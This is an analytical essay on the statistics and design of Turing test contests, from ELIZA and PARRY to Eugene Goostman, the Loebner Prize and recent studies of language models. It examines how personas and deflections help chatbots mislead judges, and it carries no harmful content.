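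Together, the five programs in 2014 escaped identification in 30 of 150 tests, or 20 percent, which is lower than 25 percent. If each program had a 20 percent chance in every test, a given program would escape ten or more times in 30 tests about 6 percent of the time, and at least one of the five would do so about 27 percent of the time. The scores ranged from two to ten. A chi-squared test on them gives a p-value of about 0.08, so by the usual standard they do not establish that the programs differed in quality. Eugene's good record in earlier contests is some separate evidence that it was better than the others.

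The assumptions are only approximately true. Every judge met all five programs, so an unusually credulous judge would have helped several of them at once. Passes would then tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one would be somewhat lower than 67 or 27 percent. The five judges in each session also talked to the same five hidden humans, and a dull or evasive human could mislead several judges. In that case the 30 verdicts carry less information than 30 independent ones, and the interval should be wider.

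The university announced a historic milestone in artificial intelligence, and such a result should hold with different judges. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program which scores 33.3 percent really is above 30, an organiser would need about 770 tests. A simple pass mark is fine for awarding a trophy, as it is for a driving test, where the candidate's performance on the day decides and nobody calculates a confidence interval.

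Wellyanto and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from similar numbers. They built a language-model system to impersonate one of themselves in chat, then asked 20 friends and colleagues which of two hidden parties was the real person. Thirteen chose correctly and seven did not, an error rate of 35 percent, which would clear the 30 percent mark. The researchers reported an exact p-value of 0.26 against chance and said that 20 rounds could reveal only large effects. They called the result suggestive and did not claim that the system had passed.

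### The mark at earlier events

In 2008 each program faced 12 judges in the comparison that counted. Andrew recalled that Warwick arrived at the symposium with news that the best score so far was 20 percent, and raised it to 25 later in the day. Sources disagree about which program earned the 25 percent. In her 2014 email to Singh, Shah credited it to Eugene, but said that Eugene came second. In her own report from October 2008, she wrote that Elbot deceived three judges and Eugene only one, a journalist from The Times. IOL and *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008) also reported at the time that Elbot fooled three of 12. The 25 percent was therefore Elbot's score, and Eugene's was one in 12, or about 8 percent. The 2008 score sheets also had an "unsure" option, which might explain a higher figure for Eugene, but Shah wrote in her email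 of judges who were convinced that it was human.

These few errors were not independent. Shah told a reader who had criticized the judges that when the journalist chose wrongly, the hidden human beside Eugene was a woman who was not a native speaker of English. The same woman sat beside Elbot in one of the tests where a judge took Elbot for a human, so her English may have contributed to two of the four errors that decided first and second place.

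The judges also had a different task from the 2014 judges. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, explain that they mixed in control pairs of two humans or two machines without telling the judges, so a judge who had recognised one party could not identify the other by elimination.

After Eugene scored 29.17 percent at Bletchley Park in 2012, Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) reported that the bar "was nearly reached". Shah later described the figure as a share of 30 judges, but no whole number out of 30 gives 29.17 percent, while seven out of 24 does. In *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, Shah, Warwick and colleagues describe the day's design, which included 60 paired tests of a machine against a human, 30 paired tests of two machines, and 30 single tests of a machine. Divided evenly among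 five programs, that gives each one 12 tests beside a human, 12 beside another machine and six alone. The 24 are probably the paired tests of both kinds, in which case Eugene's score was based partly on tests with no hidden human.

Across all five programs, judges misidentified the machine in eight of the 60 machine-human pairs, or 13 percent. In the 30 single tests, they took it for a human five times, or 17 percent, and were unsure twice. Counting the unsure verdicts raises the figure to 23 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the paired test was almost twice as hard for a machine, but that ratio depends on including those two verdicts. Even with them, a gap this large would occur by chance in roughly a quarter of such experiments if the two formats were equally hard.

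At all three events, one different verdict would have changed the outcome. Elbot needed four judges out of 12 in 2008 and got three. Eugene needed eight verdicts out of 24 in 2012 and got seven. In 2014 it needed ten out of 30 and got ten. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals for the three scores are 5 to 57, 13 to 51 and 17 to 53 percent, so the results give very little evidence on whether the best program of 2014 was better than the best of 2008.

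### Who was first

Another chatbot, Cleverbot, had exceeded 30 percent three years before Eugene. In September 2011, at a festival at the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati, it was rated 59.3 percent human from 1,334 votes. The real people there were rated 63.3 percent, a small gap even for that many votes. The Christian Science Monitor reported this result alongside Eugene's in 2014. An audience vote is weak evidence, though. Many people rated the same few conversations, so the votes were not 1,334 separate tests, and they rated how human a conversation seemed instead of choosing between a machine and a person. At the Royal Society in 2014, Cleverbot scored 7 percent. The program had changed somewhat by then, but the difference in procedure probably explains most of the drop.

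A 2012 video-game tournament, reported by UT Austin, used yet another rule. Players tagged their opponents as human or bot with a special gun. The two winning bots achieved a humanness rating of 52 percent, above both the halfway mark and the human players' average of 40 percent. The bots had to move and shoot convincingly, but they never had to answer a question.

Warwick's conditions exclude both results, and there are good reasons to require a live comparison with a human and an open conversation. But even under those conditions, the claim that Eugene was first depends on counting the "unsure" verdicts. If only the judges who took the program for a human count, Eugene scored 20 percent in 2014, less than the 25 percent Elbot scored at Reading six years earlier.

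## What five minutes and untrained judges leave untested

In 2014, each judge had five minutes for two conversations, or two and a half minutes for each if they split the time equally. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist at Vassar College and one of the judges, estimated that a judge might average only four or five exchanges with each party. He also recalled that replies were often slow.

The ten transcripts that Warwick and Shah published roughly match his estimate. The judges sent Eugene four to nine messages per test, 5.8 on average, and sent the hidden humans three to six, 4.6 on average. Eugene escaped identification in all ten of these tests, so the other twenty may have gone differently.

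Judges typed an average of 50 words to Eugene, and none typed more than 81. Much of this was small talk. In four tests the first message was just a greeting, and three judges talked to Eugene about the weather. In nine of the ten tests, the judge answered a question from Eugene about their job or where they lived, and those answers took up 11 of the 58 messages.

In Turing's sample examination about the sonnet, the judge asks four questions in about 60 words. A 2014 test would have had just enough time for one such line of questioning, but none of the ten judges kept Eugene on one subject for four questions.

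Warwick and Shah defended five minutes as Turing's own figure and a suitable starting point for the technology, but they accepted that a longer test may be stronger. They followed Turing less strictly on the judges, since his 1952 rule against experts on machines would have excluded the robotics specialist on their panel.

### The look-up table

A short test is easier to pass with stored replies. The philosopher Ned Block developed Shannon and McCarthy's look-up table objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible opening message, another to every message that could follow, and so on for up to an hour. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares this machine to the teletype in Turing's game, which relays a person's intelligence without having any. Block concluded that outward behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because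 how a machine produces its replies also matters.

The number of possible conversations grows with the length of the test. Suppose a judge has only ten plausible messages to choose from at each turn. After five turns there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible conversations. Counting the earlier turns, a table with a reply to every possible message needs 111,110 replies, which one person writing 1,000 a day could finish in under four months. After thirty turns there are 10³⁰ possible conversations, and a computer storing a billion replies a second would need more than thirty trillion years to fill the table.

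Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that a real test can rule it out. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a sceptic puts unpredictable questions to someone who claims to know something. If a bluffer has an even chance of guessing right each time, the chance of passing *k* rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ, or less than one in a thousand after ten rounds.

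He treats the judge's messages the same way, as a sample of everything a judge could say. If a program can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of messages, the probability that it does so in more than 75 of 100 sequences drawn at random is below e^(−100/16), or about one in 500. A program that does this well almost certainly has a general ability to respond sensibly, and a machine that relies on memory could have it only by storing replies to a large share of all possible conversations.

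No machine could store every possible one-minute conversation. Shieber puts the information capacity of the universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately generous figure. English carries about one bit per character, so the number of possible conversations exceeds that capacity after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate. In later calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he allowed for the time a signal needs to cross such a memory, which cut the limit to about 27 seconds. For a memory one mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

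These times assume 200 spoken words a minute, so five minutes would allow 1,000 words. The judges in the published transcripts typed far fewer to Eugene. None of them reached 140 words, or even the 90 that correspond to 27 seconds, but they all passed the limit of about 19 words for the memory one mile in radius. By Shieber's reasoning, even these short conversations were long enough to rule out a complete table on any machine that people could plausibly build.

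Eugene did not need a complete table of replies. Shieber's argument requires judges who draw their questions from the whole range of language, but a programmer can prepare for greetings, the weather, and questions about age and work. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that a program handles well. The transcript impresses onlookers but is not evidence of general ability. The 2014 judges were free to ask anything, but polite small talk has much the same effect as a cooked demo. A longer test makes stored replies easier to detect only if the judge refers back to earlier answers.

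### Lay judges and experienced questioners

Turing gave no reason for excluding experts on machines. He probably did so because an expert could identify a machine by some technical habit unrelated to thinking. He had already conceded in 1950 that a machine might think very differently from a man, and an expert would be most likely to notice the difference.

His rule allows much more demanding judges than most of those in the published transcripts. A barrister or an oral examiner, for example, may know nothing about chatbots but is used to noticing when someone has avoided a question and asking it again.

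Two of the 2014 judges asked questions that required some reasoning, but they put them only to the hidden human. One asked the human how many left hands they had, while asking Eugene about the sex of its guinea pig and the weather. This judge marked the human as a machine, gave them 20 points out of 100 for human-like conversation, and was unsure about Eugene. Another asked the human why drownings increase when ice cream sales do. The human suggested "Proximity to waves?", and the judge accepted this, although the usual answer is that hot weather causes both. The same judge gave Eugene a pun about a car that stopped with a jerk, and marked both parties as human.

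A paired test lets the judge put the same question to both parties and compare the answers. The robotics specialist did this most consistently, asking both parties five of the same questions, and still did not identify Eugene. This is only one case, but it suggests that knowing about machines doesn't make someone a good questioner. Warwick and Shah observed that Eugene was often less successful in the other transcripts when the judge dominated the conversation. They left a test with only expert judges for later.

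More recent studies have found little benefit from familiarity with chatbots. Jones and Bergen (2025) used laypeople in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, noting that Turing did not specify in 1950 whether participants should be laypeople or experts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses conversations from a 284-person experiment by Jones and Bergen, reports no consistent relationship between judges' accuracy and their age, their knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots.

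Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, with one answer in each pair by a person and the other by a language model. Frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking out the answer by OpenAI's GPT-5, but no better at picking out the human's. With the older GPT-4, chatbot use made no difference to accuracy in either task. Both studies relied on self-reported chatbot use, which is a poor measure of skill in questioning, and Zhao and colleagues' participants could not ask any questions.

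Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the judge's task. It scored about 2 on a standard measure of discrimination, where zero means guessing, both when looking for the machine's answer and when looking for the human's. People scored 0.77 and 0.27 respectively. A simple statistical model based on features such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition separated the two kinds of answer with 92.5 percent accuracy. The answers were therefore easy to tell apart, but the human judges missed most of the clues.

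Both sides of the dispute over judges can use this result. If lay judges overlook clear differences, their failure to identify the machine doesn't show that it is indistinguishable from a person, which is a good reason to want better judges. But dense punctuation has little to do with thinking, and a machine that an expert identifies by its commas fails for a reason Turing would probably have considered irrelevant.

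### What happens with more time

The best result for lay judges comes from an experiment without a time limit. For *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and, following Turing's rule, kept computer science and philosophy staff and students out of the games with a machine. Only one judge chose wrongly in 37 paired tests of GPT-4-Turbo, or under 3 percent. The judges took more than five minutes, and the researchers suggest that shorter limits may explain why models passed in other studies.

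Time may not be the whole explanation. Jones and Bergen had reported a pass under the parity standard in paired tests with a five-minute limit, and thought that longer tests "might be more exacting". Their conversations had a median of about eight messages, roughly four from each side, which is fewer than in the published conversations with Eugene. They later extended the limit to fifteen minutes in a replication that Temtsin and colleagues describe, with 396 games and 205 people. Judges correctly identified Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B in 44 percent of its games and GPT-5, which had instructions to play a persona, in 41 percent, so both models still met the parity standard.

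In the five-minute version, judges had identified the most successful model, GPT-4.5, in 24 percent of games with one group of participants and 31 percent with another. The higher figure for GPT-5 might be due to the extra time or to the change of model, which the researchers made because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The contrast with Temtsin and colleagues' result is just as hard to interpret, because the two teams tested different models and recruited their judges differently.

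Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested the same models in two settings. The easier one was a two-minute single test. The harder one was a five-minute paired test with a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for both the judge and the hidden human if the judge chose correctly. An off-the-shelf language model passed the easier test and failed the harder one. This is good evidence that a test's design affects the result, but they changed too much at once to show how much of the difference came from the extra three minutes. They also recommend experienced judges, although they recruited their own through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

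There is also some evidence that length alone does not make machines easier to detect. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who tried to tell human group discussions from ones generated by language models succeeded 61 percent of the time, and the length of the discussion had no significant overall effect. However, they could only read the discussions, while a judge with more time can also ask about whatever seems odd.

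### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor designed a much longer test to settle a bet over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. Their rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), call for three judges, three hidden humans and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by text message, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials.

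The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three hidden humans. The second condition makes the test harder to pass because the judges are generous to everyone. The rules leave the choice of judges to a committee and do not specify whether the judges should be experts.

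In the published 2014 transcripts, the judges sent about two messages a minute, counting both conversations. At that rate, each candidate would receive about 250 messages in a two-hour interview. If there were ten plausible messages at each turn, there would be 10²⁵⁰ possible conversations, which is more than Shieber's generous estimate of the number of bits in the universe. A programmer could not store replies for even a small fraction of them.

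The design's weakness is its small number of judges. If a computer had a 30 percent chance of convincing each judge independently, it would convince at least two of three in about 22 percent of trials. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but the rules include no method for combining the results of several trials.

According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the bet is worth $20,000, paid to a charity the winner chooses. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in an early pass, yet he found Eugene lacking and did not treat the Royal Society result as settling the matter. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed. The wager was still open in October 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus, answering Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, then put the chance that a computer would pass under the wager's rules at 85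 percent.

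## Personas that excuse a program's failures

A judge who gets a senseless reply can blame the machine or decide that an odd person is typing. Chatbot programmers learned in the 1960s to encourage the second explanation. They gave the program a persona (a character from whom people expect strange answers) and a stock of deflections, which avoid a question by changing the subject, joking, refusing to answer or asking a question in return.

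### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations at MIT. Weizenbaum explained how it worked so that readers would stop admiring it, and he expected them to conclude that they could have written it themselves.

ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into parts, and each template has recipes for reassembling them. For "It seems that you hate me", the template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The recipe drops the opening and puts whatever stood between "you" and "me" into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you" without using the meaning of "hate". Weizenbaum compared the method to a foreigner with little English but a good ear, who catches only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

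ELIZA also swaps first- and second-person pronouns, so "my boyfriend made me come here" returns as "your boyfriend made you come here". If a sentence contains several keywords, the program responds to the highest-ranked one. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so the program asks who in particular the user is thinking of. The reply seems perceptive because people who complain about everybody often have one person in mind. When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50 keywords.

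Joseph Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly hands patients' statements back to them. Therapy of this kind is one of the few conversations in which one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, added that the programmer therefore doesn't have to store facts about the world, because the user imagines the missing knowledge. Later writers called this tendency to read understanding into simple programs the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum thought the tendency had limits, and that users would not defend the illusion "against all odds".

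### PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford chose a persona that excused much more. Their program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains that PARRY classifies each message as malevolent, benevolent or neutral and adjusts three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raises anger, a threat raises fear, and mistrust rises with both. PARRY then picks a ready-made sentence to suit the topic and these levels. If it recognises nothing in the message, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with the old topic or starts a new one. A psychiatrist expects this behaviour from a paranoid patient, though most people would find it strange.

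Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model, and asked them to identify it. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly. Of 67 computer scientists, 32 chose correctly, or 48 percent. In 2014, Shanahan gave the same percentage for the psychiatrists PARRY had fooled.

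These judges could only read the interviews. Colby and Hilf had not told the interviewers that a program was involved, to avoid "irrelevant questions", so the interviewers had no reason to ask anything that might expose it. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if people expert in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

Colby's draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974), includes comments interviewers made while questioning PARRY. One psychiatrist asked why PARRY had brought up the underworld, and it replied by asking what information he had on it. He called this evasiveness "Pretty characteristic" of paranoia. When he asked whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed the non sequitur but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. When PARRY answered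 "How do you mean?" with "Shouldn't I be?", he remarked that his own question hadn't worked very well.

Colby then built a version called RANDOM-PARRY, which printed PARRY's sentences at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed. He again sent out transcripts paired with those of real patients. Of the 69 psychiatrists who replied, 34 identified the program and 35 did not, so experts did no better than chance against a persona with no language processing. Colby concluded that a test such a poor model can pass is probably weak.

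The psychiatrists did notice some difference. When Colby asked them to rate particular symptoms, they rated RANDOM-PARRY higher than the patients for failure to understand language, thought disorder and bizarreness. They saw that the replies made little sense, but they could attribute this to the persona's illness.

### The program that never answers

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) calls this tactic "PARRY's finesse" and finds it again in the program that won the first Loebner contest in 1991, with "whimsical conversation" as its topic. The paper also quotes a 1974 parody announcing a model of infantile autism that responds exactly as a patient does, "not at all", and can run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The parody's picture of autism is crude, but its logic is sound. The less sense people expect from a character, the less a program has to do, and a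 character who never speaks requires no program. In 2014, a judge at the Royal Society marked Cleverbot "unsure" even though it had been silent.

Shieber credited the parody to Weizenbaum in 1994 and to John McCarthy in 2014. Weizenbaum almost certainly wrote the letter in which it appeared, though McCarthy may also have told the joke. In 1994 Shieber cited as the source of his quotation a letter by Weizenbaum titled "Automating psychotherapy", on page 425 of the July 1974 issue of Communications of the ACM. He also listed another Weizenbaum letter in the September issue, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett cites a Weizenbaum letter from that issue in *Can Machines Think?* (2004). The version Shieber attributed to McCarthy is a third-person retelling in which the typewriter sits and hums.

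### Eugene's age and English

Veselov's reason for making Eugene 13 years old resembles Weizenbaum's reason for choosing a therapist. Veselov said in the University of Reading's press release that Eugene's "age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Eugene also speaks English as a second language, which excuses bad grammar and misunderstood questions.

Warwick and Shah acknowledge that the character might look like a ploy to win sympathy and explain away such faults, but reply that Eugene doesn't reveal it in most of the ten published transcripts. This is correct, since in six of them Eugene mentions neither Ukraine nor being a boy, and it gives its age in only one. But judges could infer that Eugene was not a native speaker from phrases such as "Where do you came from", particularly after the organisers' warning that some hidden humans might not be native speakers.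 Of the six judges who marked Eugene as human, four recorded a non-native speaker of English, although Eugene had named Ukraine to only one of those four. Only two of the six recorded a teenager. In these tests the foreign English seems to have helped the program more than the age that Veselov emphasised.

### Two transcripts

In the first published transcript, the judge, an actress and writer, asked Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. It called this a "provocative question", refused to answer, and suggested they go on. It could have given the same refusal to almost any question, and the refusal suited this one badly. When she invited it to go on, it replied "It is highly possible" and asked about her work. She told it, and Eugene offered to read her books if they weren't too tedious, but said they probably would be. This was its best reply, and the program needed only the keyword "writer"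 to produce it.

The judge corrected Eugene's grammar and called the program a bit rude. Two seconds later, Eugene told her to calm down. Her exclamation mark probably triggered this, because in another transcript Eugene gave the same reply one second after a judge typed "greeting!". She said she was very calm and asked "are you?" Eugene told her not to bother it with the fact that "you are very calm . . . are mine", a failed pronoun swap like ELIZA's, and then asked where she was from. She answered and asked the same question, and Eugene said it came from Odessa in Ukraine. This was the only one of her questions that Eugene answered directly. The answer came at the end of the conversation, when a Ukrainian origin could excuse everything Eugene had said before.

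The judge decided that Eugene was a human who spoke English as a second language and that the woman in the other box was a machine. Asked about her worst memory, the woman had described her poor results in some GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Warwick and Shah's only criticism of her replies is that they were perhaps a bit dull. The judge took Eugene's faults for bad manners, much as Colby's interviewer had taken PARRY's for symptoms.

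The robotics specialist in the second transcript was much stricter, and asked Eugene six short questions:

- On its height, Eugene gave a figure in centimetres and in feet and inches.
- On its weight, it said that its grandfather had taught it not to volunteer information, and asked where the judge was from.
- On its gender, it said it was a young boy, "not very ugly, by the way".
- On what it was aware of at that moment, it preferred not to talk, and asked about the judge's profession.
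- On its age, it said 13.
- On its qualifications, it refused to tell.

Eugene answered three questions and dodged three. The three it answered have fixed answers that a programmer can store. The question about awareness could have exposed Eugene, since a person might have mentioned the room or the clock, but the hidden human also gave a vague answer, "a lot of things". The judge marked both as human.

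Warwick and Shah credit Eugene with steering this conversation, and write that the judge at first ignored its questions but eventually gave in and responded. But in the transcript, the judge never told Eugene a place or a profession, and went on to the next question. Eugene's deflections succeeded without any control of the conversation, because the judge didn't challenge them.

In the other nine transcripts, Eugene did take control of the conversation by asking questions. It asked all ten judges where they were from, and four of them got the same sentence, "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". The program can ask this without understanding anything that came before. A reader of all ten transcripts soon notices the stock phrases, but each judge talked to Eugene only once.

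### Aaronson's questions

Aaronson asked the online version of Eugene questions that any 13-year-old can answer, and pressed it when it deflected. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, Eugene said it couldn't choose right then and had forgotten to ask where he was from. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs, perhaps three, and a millipede has two, though Chernobyl mutants might have up to five. Aaronson then asked for a straightforward answer about an ant, and Eugene repeated its answer about the camel word for word.

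The answer about the camel's legs was a decent joke the first time, and a judge who then changed the subject might have credited the boy with a sense of humour. But the program gave the same answer about an ant, which ruled that out. Aaronson also objected to the idea that the persona excused such answers, since he had known at 13 how many legs a camel has.

His readers tried the program too. One asked how to add two fractions, and Eugene replied that it was only 13 and still at school, even though schoolchildren learn to add fractions. Another used a translation tool to ask in Ukrainian where it lived, and reported that Eugene did not understand. A persona excuses some failures, such as a boy from Odessa not knowing much about London, but it also gives the judge new things to check, such as whether he recognises a simple question in Ukrainian.

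A third reader thought chatbots should respond to difficult questions with confusion and then abuse, because many people do. Aaronson answered that many bots already did this and that it revealed that they were bots. He wrote that a human who wants to convince a sceptical judge should engage with the question the judge asked.

### What a deflection is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio shows how much a persona protects a program. It compares how often a machine would deflect with how often a human would:

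odds of "machine" after a deflection = odds before × P(deflection | machine) / P(deflection | human)

In an invented example, a chatbot deflects 60 percent of questions, an ordinary adult 5 percent, and a reluctant foreign teenager 30 percent. If the judge expects the human to be an ordinary adult, one deflection favours "machine" by 12 to 1 (0.60/0.05). If the judge expects the teenager, the same deflection favours "machine" by only 2 to 1 (0.60/0.30).

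For independent replies, the ratios multiply. Straight answers count in the program's favour, by 0.40/0.95 against the adult and 0.40/0.70 against the teenager.

| What the judge sees | Odds of "machine" against an ordinary adult | Odds of "machine" against a reluctant foreign teenager |
|---|---|---|
| One deflection | 12 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Three deflections | 1,728 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Three deflections and three straight answers | about 129 to 1 | about 1.5 to 1 |

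The bottom row matches the pattern of the robotics specialist's questions to Eugene. A judge who started undecided would be more than 99 percent sure of having found the machine if they expected an adult, but only about 60 percent sure if they accepted the teenage persona.

The persona can work even if the judge doesn't believe in the teenager from the start. Suppose the judge thinks that one in five hidden humans is a teenager like this and the rest are ordinary adults. One deflection then favours "machine" by 6 to 1, and three by about 39 to 1, far below the 1,728 to 1 for ordinary adults alone. Each deflection counts against a human adult more than against a human teenager, so the longer Eugene avoids questions, the more likely it becomes that Eugene, if human, is a teenager. The program never has to state the persona for this to happen. This also suggests that the organisers' warning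 about children and non-native speakers mattered, because it led judges to expect more of them among the hidden humans.

Real replies are not independent. A sulky boy who refuses one question will probably refuse the next, so three refusals are weaker evidence than the multiplied figures imply. The ratio also depends on the question. Many people would refuse to give their weight to a stranger, but hardly anyone of any age would refuse to compare a shoebox with Mount Everest. The teenager's refusal rate for the shoebox question should be close to the adult's, so the persona gives the program almost no protection there.

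A paired test weakens the persona further, because one of the two parties has to be the machine. In the second transcript, the man in the other box answered all six questions, counting "a lot of things" as an answer. With the same invented figures, each straight answer from an adult favours "human" by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. Six such answers, combined with Eugene's replies, favour the correct identification by about 270 to 1, even if the judge fully accepts the teenage persona. If "a lot of things" counts as a deflection instead, the ratio falls to about 9 to 1. On the 2014 score sheet, the judge could avoid the comparison by marking both parties as human.

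### Deception, coaching and cheating

Children and foreigners are human too, and a machine that nobody could tell from a real boy from Odessa would be remarkable. Warwick and Shah argue that a program needs some character to imitate human conversation, and they point out that people often avoid questions and that politicians are very good at it. All this is true, but it shows only that people sometimes deflect questions. The judge needs to know whether the machine deflects more often than people do, and on which questions. Politicians usually understand the question they are avoiding and have something to lose by answering it, but people have little to lose by answering a question about breakfast.

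An organiser would have to compare Eugene with real Ukrainian boys to find out whether it could pass for one. Colby made this kind of comparison for PARRY, using real paranoid patients. Warwick and Shah identify only one of the hidden humans in the ten transcripts as a teenager, and their contest did not match hidden humans to personas. RANDOM-PARRY shows that matching is not enough, because a judge who expects incoherence from the human learns little from incoherence in the machine. A 13-year-old persona is a fair choice in this respect if the judge asks about things 13-year-olds know.

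Turing allowed the machine to deceive, both in the original game and in the 1952 broadcast. As Aaronson reminded a reader, the machine in the 1950 paper also makes deliberate errors so that its accuracy at arithmetic doesn't give it away. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness deflects a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge by saying it never could write poetry.

Gonçalves contrasts these remarks with two others by Turing. In the 1950 paper, Turing expected that if people taught the machine, "human fallibility" would probably be "omitted" naturally, without special "coaching". Gonçalves takes this to mean that the teachers can leave fallibility out of the lessons because the machine will pick it up from experience. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing discussed choosing a learning machine's experiences to speed up its education. He warned that someone could easily arrange them so that the machine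 developed a structure decided in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, which would exclude ELIZA and its descendants. He contrasts Turing's fifty-year project of building a machine that learns with ELIZA, which Weizenbaum had working four years after his 1962 article on making a computer appear intelligent.

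This is a good account of what Turing hoped for, but it is too strict as a rule for which programs may enter. Turing's 1951 warning is about faking the results of learning, and Eugene's developers did not present Eugene as a machine that had taught itself English. The passage on arithmetic describes a machine "programmed for playing the game", so Turing did not object to all preparation for the game. Applied strictly, the rule might also exclude a language model instructed to play a persona.

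A narrower distinction, between hiding an ability and hiding the lack of one, fits Turing's remarks better. The machine that gets a sum wrong on purpose is hiding an ability that would give it away. Eugene's answer about the camel hid the lack of an ability that the judge was trying to test. The refusal to write a sonnet could hide either, but Turing's witness goes on to answer the sum and the chess problem, so the judge has other replies to consider.

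## The Loebner Prize: rules relaxed so that programs could compete

A persona leads judges to expect less of a program. The organisers of the first Loebner Prize contest, held on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, also made the test easier by limiting what judges could ask. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass the Turing test. According to Shieber, who refereed the contest, Loebner required only that a contest take place every year and that someone win a prize each time.

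Dennett chaired the committee that planned the event, and Weizenbaum was a member. Shieber reports that the committee realised early on that no program had any chance of passing the test as Turing defined it. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, writes in his chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009) that the committee knew a test with unrestricted questions would be "a disaster". He adds that its members "took great pains to protect the computers".

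### What judges could not ask

The committee limited each conversation to one topic. Programmers chose their own topics, the organisers posted them beside the terminals, and judges had to keep to them. The rules also barred "trickery or guile" and required judges to respond naturally, as they would to another person.

Before the contest, the committee and the referees tried to agree on what counted as a trick. One suggestion was to allow anything a person might say to a stranger sitting next to them on a plane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Aaronson's question to Eugene about a shoebox and Mount Everest would have broken this rule.

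The rule limiting each conversation to one topic was no clearer. A judge asked a hidden human whose topic was Shakespeare why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees looking over the human's shoulder could not decide whether the question was still about Shakespeare. She answered "His brooding" and went back to the plays. It was a good question because it connected two subjects, like the one about Mr Pickwick and Christmas in Turing's paper, but the rule discouraged such questions.

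Shieber argues that restricting conversation to a narrow topic does not make it any simpler, because someone who can really talk about Washington can also talk about buildings, food and animals. He compares the rule to asking Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating machines, for a machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would have been no easier to build. The rule helped programmers who relied on stock replies much more, because they had fewer messages to prepare for.

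Dennett himself had warned against this kind of rule in a 1985 essay, which Shieber quotes. He called unspoken limits on judges' questions a common misuse of the test that makes people overestimate existing programs.

### The results of 1991

The committee also dropped Turing's pairing of one program with one human. Epstein explains that each program would have needed an equally matched human, and that programs paired with different humans would have been hard to rank against each other. Instead, every judge talked to every hidden party in turn and ranked them all from least to most human-like. The judge then drew a line in the ranking between those they believed were programs and those they believed were humans. The best-ranked program won the year's prize, and the line was used only to record the judges' mistakes. Judges knew that there were at least two programs and at least two humans.

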